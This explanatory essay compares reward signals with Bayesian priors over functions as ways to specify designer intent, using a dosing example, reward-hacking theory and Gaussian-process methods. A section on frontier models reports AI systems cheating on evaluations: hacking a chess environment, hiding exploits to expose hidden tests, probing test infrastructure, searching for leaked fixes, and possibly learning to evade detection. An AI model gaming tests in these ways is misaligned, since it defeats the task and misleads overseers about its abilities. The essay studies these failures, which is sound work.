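# Can priors over functions encode designer intent more robustly than reward signals?

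## Rewards, priors over functions, and what robust specification means

A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from data or from trial and error, and someone has to specify what that behaviour should be in a form a computer can use. For systems that act, this is usually a reward signal, a number assigned to behaviour or its outcomes that the system is trained to increase. A designer can also write a prior over functions, where a function is a complete rule for turning inputs into outputs. The prior is a probability distribution over these rules, which the designer fixes before any training data come in. It makes some rules likely and others unlikely, and training then uses the data to select among them.

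Whether designers use rewards or priors over functions, they are trying to convey an intent, meaning the behaviour they would endorse across all inputs the system may meet, including inputs nobody thought of. Nobody can write that out in full, so whatever a designer writes will differ somewhere from what they want or from how the world is. Such a difference is called misspecification, and a method of specifying behaviour is robust if misspecification does limited damage under it. Rewards have often failed this standard. It is less clear whether priors over functions do better, because they fail in different places.

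### Basic terms

Reinforcement learning is training by reward. The system chooses actions using a policy, a rule that maps each situation to an action or to a probability for each possible action. The true reward is the one that would express the designer's intent exactly. Designers almost never have it, so they train on a substitute, called the proxy reward. Reward hacking occurs when a system increases the proxy reward while doing worse on the true reward.

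The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the "proxy gap" as Δ(x, y) = r\*(x, y) − r̃(x, y), where x is an input, y an output, r\* the true reward and r̃ the proxy. It calls a proxy misspecified if the proxy ranks outputs differently from the true reward. By this definition, a proxy that swaps two outputs is misspecified, but one that doubles every true score is not, because it preserves the ranking.

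Priors belong to Bayesian statistics. Write f for a candidate function and D for the training data. The prior p(f) is the probability of f before the data, the likelihood p(D | f) is the probability that f gives to the data, and the posterior p(f | D) is the probability of f afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them:

p(f | D) ∝ p(D | f) × p(f)

The designer's advance judgement enters through p(f) and the evidence through p(D | f).

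### A dosing model

Suppose a hospital builds a model that recommends insulin doses and trains it only on records from adults. The hospital will also treat children, and the designer intends that no child receive more than M units in a dose, whatever the glucose reading.

The designer could train the model with a reward. A sensor under the skin reports glucose every few minutes, and the model earns one point for each reading inside the target range. This is a reasonable proxy for adults, since a higher score mostly means better care. But the reward doesn't account for the maximum dose M. If a child arrives with a very high reading, a dose above M may bring the reading into range sooner and earn more points than a permitted dose.

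Or the designer could write a prior over dosing functions, where a dosing function takes a patient's age, weight and glucose reading and returns a dose. The prior gives very little probability to any function that exceeds M for a child. To see how this survives training, take two functions that agree on every adult. Function f₁ keeps children below M and f₂ does not. The adult records are equally probable under both, so the likelihoods cancel:

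p(f₁ | D) / p(f₂ | D) = p(f₁) / p(f₂)

If the designer made f₁ a thousand times more likely than f₂ at the start, it is still a thousand times more likely after a million adult records. The main attraction of specifying behaviour this way is that the instruction about children holds even though no child appears in the data. The same equation also creates the main worry, which is that the adult records won't correct M if the designer wrote down the wrong one.

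### Belief, wish, and what the prior is about

A prior normally represents a belief about what is true, whereas a designer's intent concerns what should happen. Hospital records full of paediatric overdoses would be evidence against the belief that "children rarely receive more than M", but not against the requirement that "children must never receive more than M". Using a prior to encode a requirement therefore needs some justification, which depends on which of three objects the prior describes.

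The prior may describe a predictor. In the hospital, this could be a function that forecasts a patient's glucose after a given dose, with a prior that the same dose lowers a child's glucose more than an adult's. This prior is a belief in the ordinary sense, so it can be true or false. It carries the designer's intent only indirectly, because a separate rule has to turn the forecast into a dose, and the maximum dose belongs in that rule.

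The prior may describe the policy, as the dosing prior above does. The probability of a dosing function is then the chance that the designer would accept it. This turns the designer's wish into a belief about the designer, which Bayes' rule can update, provided the likelihood does not assume that the designer approves of every recorded dose.

The prior may instead describe the reward function. The designer admits to not knowing the true reward, assigns probabilities to several candidates, and treats the sensor score as evidence about what they want.

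For predictors in particular, there is a reason to keep preferences out of training. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) compares two ways of building a predictor whose users care more about some errors than others. One trains the predictor to give accurate probabilities and applies the preferences afterwards, through the threshold for acting. The other builds the preferences into the training loss by giving more weight to the errors users care about most. Without limits on learning, both would lead to the same decisions. When data, capacity or optimisation are limited, Gans shows that under certain conditions the weighted loss reduces what the learner gains from making fine distinctions, and its probabilities shrink towards the average.

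In a hypothetical example, a classifier warns of dangerously low blood sugar. A false alarm has a loss of 2 and a missed episode has a loss of 3, so the best rule is to warn when the probability of an episode reaches 2/(2 + 3) = 0.4. An accurate classifier sorts patients into two equal groups with risks of 0.1 and 0.5 and warns the second group, for an average loss of 0.65. Suppose weighted training instead separates the patients less sharply, into equal groups with risks of 0.25 and 0.35. Neither group reaches 0.4, so nobody gets a warning and the average loss rises to 0.9. Moving the threshold afterwards does not help, because it cannot recover the distinction between patients with risks of 0.1 and 0.5.

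Gans notes that some common ways of scaling the weights can break these conditions, in which case weighted training might even sharpen the predictions. The advice also reverses when people use probabilities poorly. Gans cites a study of radiologists who often overrode accurate AI scores with worse judgements, a setting where a tool with the preferences built in can do better. For the hospital, though, the argument favours an unweighted glucose predictor and a maximum on the dose.

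### How an imperfect reward goes wrong

A designer with an imperfect reward would like to know whether it is good enough. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave this question a precise form. Let J₁(π) be the expected total reward of policy π under one reward function and J₂(π) its expected total under another. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

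J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward is unhackable if no increase in its expected value can lower the expected true reward. An unhackable proxy can still miss distinctions that the true reward makes.

Their household robot example shows how a small change can make a proxy hackable. The true reward gives one point each for cleaning the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms together. Small changes also matter when a proxy ignores differences in the rooms' values. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives one point for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 in truth, above cleaning the kitchen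 alone.

The robot in that example either cleans a room or does not, but most real training methods search among stochastic policies, which assign a probability to each action. Skalse and colleagues proved a much stricter result for the set of all such policies: two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them values every policy the same or the two rank all policies identically. A useful proxy that ranks policies even slightly differently from the true reward is therefore always hackable.

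The reason is that a policy's value is linear in its state-action visit counts. The visit count F(s, a) is how often, on average, the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits given less weight, and the policy's value is J = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a). This works like a shopping bill, with rewards as prices and visit counts as quantities. If one price list has apples at 1 and pears at 2, and another has apples at 1 and pears at 3, swapping five apples for two pears lowers the first bill by 1 and raises the second by 1. Some exchange like this exists whenever relative prices differ between two lists. Stochastic policies allow small adjustments of visit counts in every direction the environment permits, so such an exchange is always available among them.

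The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that score nearly as well as possible, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, because both sets leave room for small adjustments in every direction. It no longer applies if we consider only a finite set of policies, in which case every true reward has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. But finding that proxy is difficult, because checking a proxy against the definition requires the true reward, which the designer doesn't have.

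The theorem also does not show that a hackable proxy will lead to hacking, as Skalse and colleagues stress. Their definition counts every pair of policies that the proxy ranks wrongly, including pairs that no training run would reach. They suggest that future work weight these pairs by how likely training is to reach them. The theorem covers only finite environments. They conclude that, to prevent hacking, designers must limit the set of policies, limit optimisation or stop optimising rewards.

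A prior over policies is one way to limit the set of policies. In the dosing model, suppose the pump reduces any child's dose above M to M. This removes the worst failure but leaves a smaller decision problem with its own full set of stochastic policies. The theorem applies to that problem too, so the sensor score can still rise while care gets worse at doses below M.

Gans uses a small language-model example that clearly shows how reward hacking grows with optimisation. For some prompt, the model has three possible responses, which it gives with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true chances of being acceptable are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward mixes this true quality (weight 0.6) with a spurious feature (weight 0.4) on which the responses score 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0, so the rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Across the model's normal output, the reward looks informative because it correlates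 positively with acceptability and ranks the two common responses correctly. Its one mistake is to rank the third response highest, but the model rarely gives that response.

Training then multiplies each response's probability by exp(reward/λ) and rescales. Here λ is the weight on a KL term that penalises moving away from the starting model, so a smaller λ means harder optimisation. Gans gives the starting point and the limit, and the table's intermediate rows follow from the same formula.

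| λ | Probability of the third response | Expected reward | Expected true acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 0.613 | 0.857 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| towards 0 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

The reward rises with every row of the table, while true acceptability rises at first and then falls far below its starting value. A designer who stopped at λ = 0.05 would have good reason to trust the reward and optimise harder. Wang and colleagues describe the same pattern in large models. Early in training, a high proxy score goes with real quality. Strong optimisation then drives the model towards outputs that were rare when the evaluator was built, where the proxy no longer tracks anything the designer cares about.

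Reward hacking also appears in training runs. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a test bed for studying how reward hacking emerges, the true reward stopped rising once cheating began for two of the Qwen language models that learned to hack, and fell for two others. Skalse and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Pan and others in which training on hand-made proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings. The other four showed no hacking, which fits their caution that a hackable proxy may never be hacked.

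### Reward hacking in frontier models

Reports of reward hacking by the most capable language models began to accumulate in 2025. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI, covered OpenAI's reasoning model o3. On one set of research tasks, METR staff inspected suspiciously high scores by hand, then read every run in the three task families where they had found hacking. They found far more cases by reading every run, because many attempts at hacking fail. Counting only successful hacks therefore underestimates how often models try to hack.

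In the same year, Palisade Research told models to win a chess game against Stockfish, an engine they cannot beat. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that o3 hacked the game environment in 88% of its runs and never won by normal play, while the earlier o1-preview attempted a hack in 36% of 123 runs. Because the models could not win honestly, these rates reflect about as strong an incentive to cheat as a test can create.

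Hacking has since become frequent enough to make measurements of ability unreliable. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same software. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR wanted to estimate the length of the tasks that the model completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. The estimate was about 11 hours when cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours when it counted as success. Excluding the cheated runs gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

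Telling a model what one wants helps, but not reliably. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 frontier models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts and had all 1,518 transcripts audited. With the ordinary prompt, 37.1% of passes involved cheating, and the average pass rate was 41.5% with those passes included and 26.1% without them. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure, cut the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, four models cheated more under it, and some of the remaining cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test infrastructure. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists a case where the instruction didn't help. The hacking rate was 80% under the original prompt and 95% when the prompt asked for methods the task's designer likely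 intended.

MIRI also retells a milder case that resembles Gans's third response. An OpenAI reward model gave slightly higher scores to text that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so models trained on it learned to mention them. OpenAI then used some of those models' output to fine-tune new models, and several models persistently mentioned creatures that nobody had asked for.

Current models differ greatly in how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan publishes the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a full range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The estimates are rough. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%,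 with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. But a gap between 1% and 60% is too large to be noise, so reward-trained systems need not hack often on tasks like these.

The behaviour returns on harder tasks. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models difficult repairs in large software projects, in a sandbox with every trace of the official fix removed. Nearly all of the models searched for the fix anyway, mostly after an honest attempt had stalled. Gui suggests that they learned the habit in training environments that did leak answers. This is a conjecture, since Gui could not see the training runs, but it fits the pattern because searching for a missing answer earns nothing in the test itself.

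The newest models may be better behaved. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. However, METR had warned in June that a sharp drop in visible misbehaviour could worry it more, because a model might have learned to avoid detection, and that tests run just before release cannot settle whether a model has improved or learned to hide its misbehaviour. All of these figures concern systems that learned from rewards. They show that the problem is real and varies enormously in size, but not how systems built around an explicit prior over functions would have behaved.

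### Four tests of robustness

Comparing the two methods needs a standard that applies to both. Four tests cover most of what the examples so far have thrown up.

The **sensitivity** test measures how far behaviour moves when the specification is slightly wrong. In Gans's example, correcting the third response's reward from 0.64 to 0.61 raises the acceptability of the outcome under unlimited optimisation from 0.4 to 0.9. At λ = 0.1, the same correction raises it only from 0.824 to 0.828. The effect of a small error in the reward therefore depends on how hard the system optimises it. With the dosing prior, an M that is 10% too high permits doses 10% too high, a proportionate error. But if some records give age in months, a nine-year-old is entered as 108, counts as an adult, and loses the protection of the maximum altogether.

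An error may also grow as optimisation or data increase. The table shows a reward whose error grows with optimisation. Under Bayes' rule, each new record multiplies the likelihood, so plentiful records tend to overwhelm a mistaken prior, but the mistake remains unchanged where there are no records. Plentiful records can also overwhelm a correct prior. If the hospital adds paediatric records that contain overdoses, and the model treats them as examples to follow, the evidence starts to count against the maximum dose.

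**Coverage.** Every specification leaves out cases, and its robustness depends on what the system does in them. Training on adults with the sensor reward never scores a dose for a child, so the dose a child gets depends on how the model happens to extend what it learned. A prior over functions gives probabilities to doses for every possible patient, including a premature baby whom the designer never considered. Whether that is better depends on where those probabilities came from. The designer chose M with care, but much of the rest of the prior may follow from a formula picked for mathematical convenience, in which case the baby's dose depends on a default that no one examined.

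A posterior over functions can help a system detect cases its specification doesn't cover and hand them to a person. When many dosing functions fit the adult records equally well but disagree about a particular child, their doses vary widely, and the software can refer the child to a doctor. A policy trained only on the sensor score returns a single dose with no such measure of uncertainty. But the spread of doses also depends on the prior. If the prior concentrates on one wrong dose for children, the spread is narrow and the software makes no referral, so the method should be tested on whether it flags the patients who need a doctor.

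## How a prior over functions is written down and trained with

In the dosing example, the designer only had to compare two functions. A real prior has to cover every function the model could learn. A neural network has too many to list, because its function depends on adjustable numbers called weights, which may run into the billions. The designer therefore needs a short description of the functions they find plausible, and a training method that steers the network toward those functions.

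### Why a prior on weights is hard to read

Much of the work on this problem uses Bayesian neural networks, for which training seeks a probability distribution over weights instead of one setting. The usual prior gives every weight an independent Gaussian distribution with mean zero. This takes a line of code to write, and it does imply a prior over functions:

p(f) = ∫ p(f | w) p(w) dw

Here w is the set of all the network's weights, and p(f | w) puts all its probability on the one function that the network computes with those weights. A function is therefore likely if likely weights produce it. The formula rarely has a closed-form solution, so to see which functions a weight prior favors, a designer has to draw random weights, plot the resulting function, and repeat.

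A toy network shows how misleading a prior over weights can be. If each layer has one unit that multiplies its input by one weight, the network computes a straight line whose slope is the product of the weights. If every weight has mean 0 and variance 1, the typical size of the slope (its geometric mean) is 0.53 with one layer, 0.28 with two and 0.006 with eight. The average squared slope stays at 1 because a few of the networks are extremely steep. A designer who adds layers without changing the weight prior therefore gets a prior over functions that favors nearly flat lines, with rare steep ones.

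Realistic networks have similar problems. Tran, Rossi and colleagues (2020), in *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning*, drew functions from networks of two, four and eight layers under the same standard prior, and the functions from the deeper networks were nearly horizontal lines. They also tested LeNet5, a small image classifier, on handwritten digits, and each random draw of weights put nearly all the images into a single class. Averaged over 200 draws, the classes looked about equally likely, so a designer who checked only the average would have missed the problem.

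Fortuin (2021), in *Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning*, argues that this prior is not neutral, although people often choose it because it seems to be. In high dimensions, it forces the weights onto a thin spherical shell. With a million weights, for example, the weight vector's distance from zero is almost always between 997 and 1,003. Fortuin also points to the "cold posterior effect", where artificially sharpening the posterior gives better predictions than the posterior from Bayes' rule, and takes this as a sign that the prior is misspecified. However, early studies of small networks found no conclusive fault with Gaussian priors, and Tran and colleagues accept that they are sometimes adequate.

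The architecture matters too. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) uses the term inductive bias for the assumptions that come with a model's design and training procedure. These assumptions can help, but they mean that the same weight prior expresses different beliefs in different networks.

### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a prior that a designer can read directly. It is a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, and two ingredients determine it. The mean function m(x) gives the expected output at each input before any data. The kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the outputs at two inputs, and so determines how much an observation at one input affects the prediction at another. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

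k(x, x′) = α² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

The amplitude α sets how far functions typically deviate from the mean. The length scale ℓ sets how quickly they vary, so a large ℓ means that distant inputs should still have similar outputs. Other kernels produce periodic or rougher functions.

Take a mean of zero, α = 1 and ℓ = 1, and suppose we observe the value 2 at input 0, without noise. Bayes' rule gives a Gaussian posterior at every other input x, with

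mean = 2 exp(−x²/2) and variance = 1 − exp(−x²).

The table shows the results, along with those for a length scale of 3.

| Input | Mean, ℓ = 1 | Variance, ℓ = 1 | Mean, ℓ = 3 | Variance, ℓ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1.21 | 0.63 | 1.89 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.98 | 1.60 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 0.63 |

With ℓ = 1, the observation has almost no influence at input 3, where the prediction is close to the prior's mean of 0 and variance of 1. With ℓ = 3, the prediction there is still 1.21. The observation is not evidence for either length scale, because both priors gave the value 2 at input 0 the same probability. The designer has to choose between them, as with the two dosing functions that agreed on every adult.

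Even a number as readable as the length scale is easy to get wrong, because papers write the kernel differently. Tran and colleagues leave out the 2 in the denominator. Fortuin writes exp(−λ(x − x′)²) and calls λ the length scale, although a larger λ makes functions vary faster. A designer who sets the length scale to 2 would get a prediction of 1.76 at input 1 under the formula above, 1.56 under Tran's and 0.27 under Fortuin's.

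Gaussian processes are also closely related to neural networks. Neal showed in the 1990s that a network with one hidden layer and independent random weights turns into a Gaussian process as the layer becomes infinitely wide. The output is a sum of one small contribution from each hidden unit, and a sum of many independent contributions tends towards a Gaussian. The limiting process has mean zero and the kernel

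k(x, x′) = σ_w² E[φ(w·x + b) φ(w·x′ + b)] + σ_b²

where φ is the activation function (the nonlinear function that each hidden unit applies), w and b are a hidden unit's random weights and bias, and σ_w² and σ_b² are the variances of the output weights, rescaled for width, and of the output bias. Later work extended the result to deep and convolutional networks.

This formula starts from a network and gives its kernel. A designer usually wants to go the other way, from a kernel to a network, but exact solutions exist for only a few kernels. The designer could instead use a Gaussian process without a network, which works well on small problems. But the time needed for exact calculation grows with the cube of the number of data points, and a simple kernel cannot learn useful features of images or text as a network can. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to give a network the prior of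 a Gaussian process.

### Matching the weight prior to a Gaussian process

Tran and colleagues keep a prior on the weights but tune it until the functions it produces resemble draws from a chosen Gaussian process. Their algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Pick a finite set of inputs, for example 100 points, of which 70 come from the training data and 30 are random.
2. Draw functions from the Gaussian process and from the network, and record their values at those inputs.
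3. Estimate the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of values, which is the average distance one would have to move the values in one set to turn it into the other. A helper network does this by searching for a smooth score that differs as much as possible between the two sets.
4. Adjust the variances of the weight prior to reduce the distance.

This doesn't use the training labels, so the result is still a prior. Ordinary Bayesian training follows, here by drawing many samples of the weights from the posterior.

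The main image benchmark was CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The results are old and the networks are tiny by current standards, but the comparison is still useful because it includes each weight prior with and without tuning. A "hierarchical" prior also treats the variance of each layer's weights as random. The figures are percentages of test images classified correctly.

| Network | Gaussian | Gaussian, tuned | Hierarchical | Hierarchical, tuned | Ensemble of 5 ordinary networks |
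|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet5 | 74.65 | 75.15 | 75.22 | 76.51 | 71.13 |
| PreResNet20 | 85.34 | 86.86 | 87.26 | 88.20 | 87.77 |
| VGG16 | 81.47 | 83.34 | 86.03 | 87.03 | 81.96 |

Tuning improved accuracy in every case, by 0.5 to 1.9 percentage points. On VGG16, however, switching to the hierarchical prior added 4.6 points before any tuning, and tuning added only one more. Much of that improvement came from a more flexible weight prior, which is no easier to interpret than the original. On PreResNet20, sharpening the posterior under the standard prior gave 87.70% accuracy, higher than with the tuned Gaussian prior.

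The Gaussian process in these tests also encoded very little about photographs, mainly the belief that images with similar pixels should get similar class scores. Tran and colleagues call their choice of Gaussian processes "essentially heuristic" because no theory shows that they are the best prior for a network.

### Applying the prior during training

A designer can also leave the weight prior alone and apply the function prior during training. One way is variational inference, which approximates the posterior by a simpler distribution q. Training adjusts q to maximise

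E_q[log p(D | f)] − KL(q ‖ p)

The first term is larger when functions drawn from q fit the data. The second is the KL divergence, KL(q ‖ p) = E_q[log q(f) − log p(f)], which measures how far q departs from the prior p. In 2019, Sun and others proposed a version in which both distributions are over functions and the prior is a Gaussian process.

This divergence is infinite for most priors of interest. A KL divergence is infinite whenever q gives positive probability to a set that has probability zero under p. Suppose p spreads its probability over a sheet of paper and q puts all of its probability on a pencil line. The line has no area, so it has probability zero under p, even if it runs through the regions where p is most concentrated. Similarly, a network with a million weights can produce at most a million-dimensional family of functions, while a typical Gaussian process spreads its probability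 over infinitely many dimensions and gives that family probability zero. The Wasserstein distance doesn't have this problem because it measures how far the probability has to move, which may be only a short distance.

In practice, the software compares q and p at a finite set of inputs, where the divergence can be finite. But adding inputs can only increase the divergence, so the strength of the prior depends on how many inputs the software uses. *FSP-Laplace* (Cinquin, Pförtner and colleagues, 2024) also notes that these finite-input divergences are hard to estimate.

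Their own method avoids the KL divergence. It looks for the MAP estimate, the single most probable function under the posterior, and adds uncertainty around it afterwards. "Most probable" needs a special definition here, because there is no ordinary probability density over an infinite-dimensional space of functions. They compare the probabilities of smaller and smaller neighbourhoods around each function instead. This leads to a training loss with two parts:

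−Σ log p(yᵢ | f(xᵢ, w)) + ½ (f(C, w) − m(C))ᵀ K⁻¹ (f(C, w) − m(C))

The first part measures the misfit to the data, and the second penalizes departure from the prior. C is a set of context points, the inputs at which training evaluates and enforces the prior. The prior mean at those points is m(C), and K is the matrix of kernel values between them. The algorithm draws new context points at every step, and the choice of points matters most for inputs unlike the training data.

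The penalty encodes smoothness by being larger for functions that change too quickly. With the earlier kernel, ℓ = 1 and context points 0 and 1, the prior correlation between the function's values at the two points is 0.61. A function with the value 1 at both points gets a penalty of 0.62. A function with the values 1 and −1 is just as far from the mean at each point, but it gets a penalty of 2.54 because it changes too quickly. The prior density of the second pair of values is about one-seventh that of the first.

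After training, the method estimates uncertainty with a Laplace approximation. It treats the network as linear in its weights near their trained values and fits a Gaussian around those values, which is wide in directions where changing the weights barely raises the loss. Cinquin and colleagues tested the method on two scientific problems. They forecast carbon dioxide at the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, using a kernel that other researchers had designed for this record. They also estimated currents in the Gulf of Mexico from drifting buoys, using a kernel that reflects known physical properties of ocean flow. In the table, better results have lower squared error and higher log-likelihood, which also accounts for the stated uncertainty.

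| Task and measure | FSP-Laplace | Function-space variational inference | Laplace with a weight prior | Gaussian process alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide, squared error | 8.90 | 38.38 | 28.26 | 35.66 |
| Carbon dioxide, log-likelihood | −6,015 | −13,595 | −16,140 | −2,124 |
| Currents, squared error | 0.0169 | 0.0184 | 0.0320 | 0.0131 |
| Currents, log-likelihood | 0.28 | −35.27 | −126,845 | −0.51 |

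These 2024 results are the clearest sign in this group of studies that a well-informed function prior can be worth the effort. Compared with the weight prior, it cut the squared error by about two-thirds on one task and by almost half on the other. The networks' uncertainty estimates were still unreliable, though. On the carbon dioxide data, all the networks underestimated the noise, and the plain Gaussian process had by far the best log-likelihood. The function prior's advantage was also smaller where the designers knew less. FSP-Laplace and the weight prior both reached 98.9% accuracy on handwritten digits, and on pictures of clothing FSP-Laplace reached 90.9% and the weight prior 89.7%.

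### Changing the activation function or the weight density

Because the kernel in the infinite-width formula depends on the activation function φ, a designer can also look for a φ that produces the kernel they want. In *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations*, Sendera, Sorkhei and Kuśmierczyk (2025) represent φ as a very small network and repeatedly adjust it, together with the weight variances, until a network with one wide hidden layer behaves like the target Gaussian process. For wide networks, the Wasserstein distance has a simple formula, so no helper network is needed.

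On a one-dimensional regression problem, their prior was closer to the target than the three versions from Tran and colleagues, with a distance of 7.2 against 7.6 to 8.4. After training on data, however, their posterior was farther from the correct one than Tran's were, with a distance of 10.9 against 5.8 to 7.0, and their method did worse on all eleven measures in the paper's table. The paper nevertheless describes the posteriors as matching or beating Tran's. In a separate classification test, the posterior from the learned activations closely matched the correct one on most measures.

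The regression result matters for encoding intent this way because people use only the trained system. The result may occur because the data pick out a small, unusual part of the prior, where the match may be poor even if it is good on average. Whatever the explanation, a designer who inspects draws from the prior still has to inspect the trained model.

The newest of these methods needs no matching stage. Alberts and Bilionis (2026), in *Bayesian neural networks with interpretable priors from Mercer kernels*, write the density of the weights directly in terms of the function they produce. They use Mercer's theorem, which breaks a kernel down into a list of basic patterns φₙ, each with a number λₙ for how much of that pattern the prior expects. The log of their prior density is, up to a constant,

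−½ Σ ⟨f, φₙ⟩² / λₙ

where ⟨f, φₙ⟩ is the amount of pattern n in the network's function f. Patterns with a small λₙ are expensive. For Brownian motion, the jagged path of a randomly moving particle, the tenth pattern costs 361 times as much as the same amount of the first. The density still applies to weights, however, so a function that many weight settings can produce gets extra probability that the kernel never assigned to it.

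The computation needed to evaluate this prior grows only in proportion to the number of weights. Its accuracy depends on how many patterns the designer keeps. For Brownian motion, it took about 1,000 patterns before the networks' values passed a statistical comparison with the true process at most points in time, and even then they failed close to the start. The usual rule of keeping 99% of the variance would have kept only about 20, but networks drawn from that prior were visibly too smooth. Adding layers made the match worse. For the squared-exponential kernel, probably the most widely used, the calculation became unstable after roughly 100 patterns, too few for a good approximation. A designer may therefore have to choose a kernel that the software can compute accurately, even if another would describe their beliefs better.

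### What designers encode in practice

Engineers often know more about a system than a kernel can express, and some of that knowledge is already in a simulator. *Simulation Priors for Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (Treven, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) turns a simple simulator into a prior over functions. For a pendulum, the simulator is a textbook equation whose inputs include the mass and length. The engineer chooses a plausible range for each of these. Each random draw from the ranges produces a different function that maps the pendulum's current state to its next one, and together these functions form the prior.

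The textbook equation leaves out friction and air resistance, so the method adds a random function from a Gaussian process to each simulated one:

h(x) = g(x, parameters) + gap(x)

The amplitude of the gap term represents how wrong the simulator might be, and its length scale represents how smoothly the error should vary. Setting them lets the engineer account in advance for an imperfect specification. The gap term made no clear difference on three of four simulated systems because varying the simulator's parameters was enough. It helped on the pendulum once there was plenty of data.

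In the most demanding test, a radio-controlled car had to learn to park in reverse by drifting. The prior came from a simple steering model that leaves out tyre sliding. With this prior, the car needed about half as many practice runs as with a generic one. It drove close to the target on its first run and parked almost perfectly by its tenth, while the car without this prior was still driving away from the target on its tenth.

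The prior only described how the car moves. A reward specified that the car should park, and ordinary reinforcement learning trained the policy inside the learned model of the car. If that reward had been slightly wrong, a better model of the car would have made the error easier to exploit, so a good prior on a predictor can make reward hacking worse.

The priors in the other applications also encode beliefs about the world, rather than about which outputs a person would accept. The carbon dioxide kernel encodes seasonal cycles and slow trends, and the ocean kernel encodes how water flows. Alberts and Bilionis mainly consider inverse problems, where a scientist infers a hidden physical quantity from measurements and the designer chooses how smooth to assume that quantity is.

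Using the same tools on a policy requires more care, because smoothness can conflict with what the designer wants. Suppose the hospital puts a Gaussian process prior directly on the dosing function, with a length scale of ten years for age. The doses for two otherwise identical patients aged 17 and 19 have a prior correlation of 0.98. If the amplitude is 5 units, their doses typically differ by about 1 unit under this prior. Training on adult records would therefore pull the 17-year-old's dose towards the adult dose, even if the designer intended a sharp change at 18.

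The designer could fix this with a kernel that makes children's doses independent of adults'. The adult records would then have no effect on a child's dose, which would stay where the designer set it. But a Gaussian prior gives some probability to every value. With a mean 30% below the maximum M and a standard deviation of 10% of M, about one dose in 740 drawn from the prior would still exceed M. Making the maximum a rule requires a different kind of prior.

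## Encoding rules as a prior, a penalty or a hard constraint

Much of what a designer wants takes the form of a rule about outputs, such as a maximum dose for children. Three common ways to give a network such a rule are to build it into the prior, add a penalty to the training loss for breaking it, or design the network so that no setting of its weights can break it. Priors and penalties are nearly the same, which affects whether a prior can be more robust than a reward.

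### Output-constrained networks

*Incorporating Interpretable Output Constraints in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Yang, Lorch and colleagues, 2020) describes a rule by the inputs it covers and the outputs it concerns. A positive constraint lists the outputs the network should give for those inputs, and a negative constraint lists the outputs it must not give. The maximum dose is a negative constraint that forbids all doses above M for every patient under 18. Designers often know only one of the two forms. For example, a doctor may be sure that a dose above M is dangerous without knowing the right dose.

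A Bayesian network produces a distribution over outputs, so whether it obeys a rule is a matter of degree. It satisfies a constraint up to a tolerance ε if, for every input the rule covers,

P(output breaks the rule | input) ≤ ε.

The constraint is hard if ε = 0. The Gaussian dosing prior that put one dose in 740 above M has an ε of about 0.00135.

To build a prior that favours obedient functions, Yang and colleagues start from an ordinary weight prior p(w) and multiply it by a score for how well the network obeys the rule at a sample of inputs x₁ to x_T:

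p_C(w) ∝ p(w) × g(f(x₁, w)) × … × g(f(x_T, w))

For a positive constraint on a number, g can be a Gaussian centred on the correct value, or a mixture of Gaussians if more than one value is acceptable. For a negative constraint, g = exp(−γv), where v is close to 1 if the output is forbidden and close to 0 if it is allowed. The designer sets γ to control how heavily to penalise each violation.

Suppose the hospital's software draws 20 imaginary children with various ages, weights and glucose readings, and γ = 5. A dosing function that stays below M for all 20 keeps its original prior probability. A function that exceeds M for one child becomes about 150 times less likely, and one that exceeds it for three, about 3 million times.

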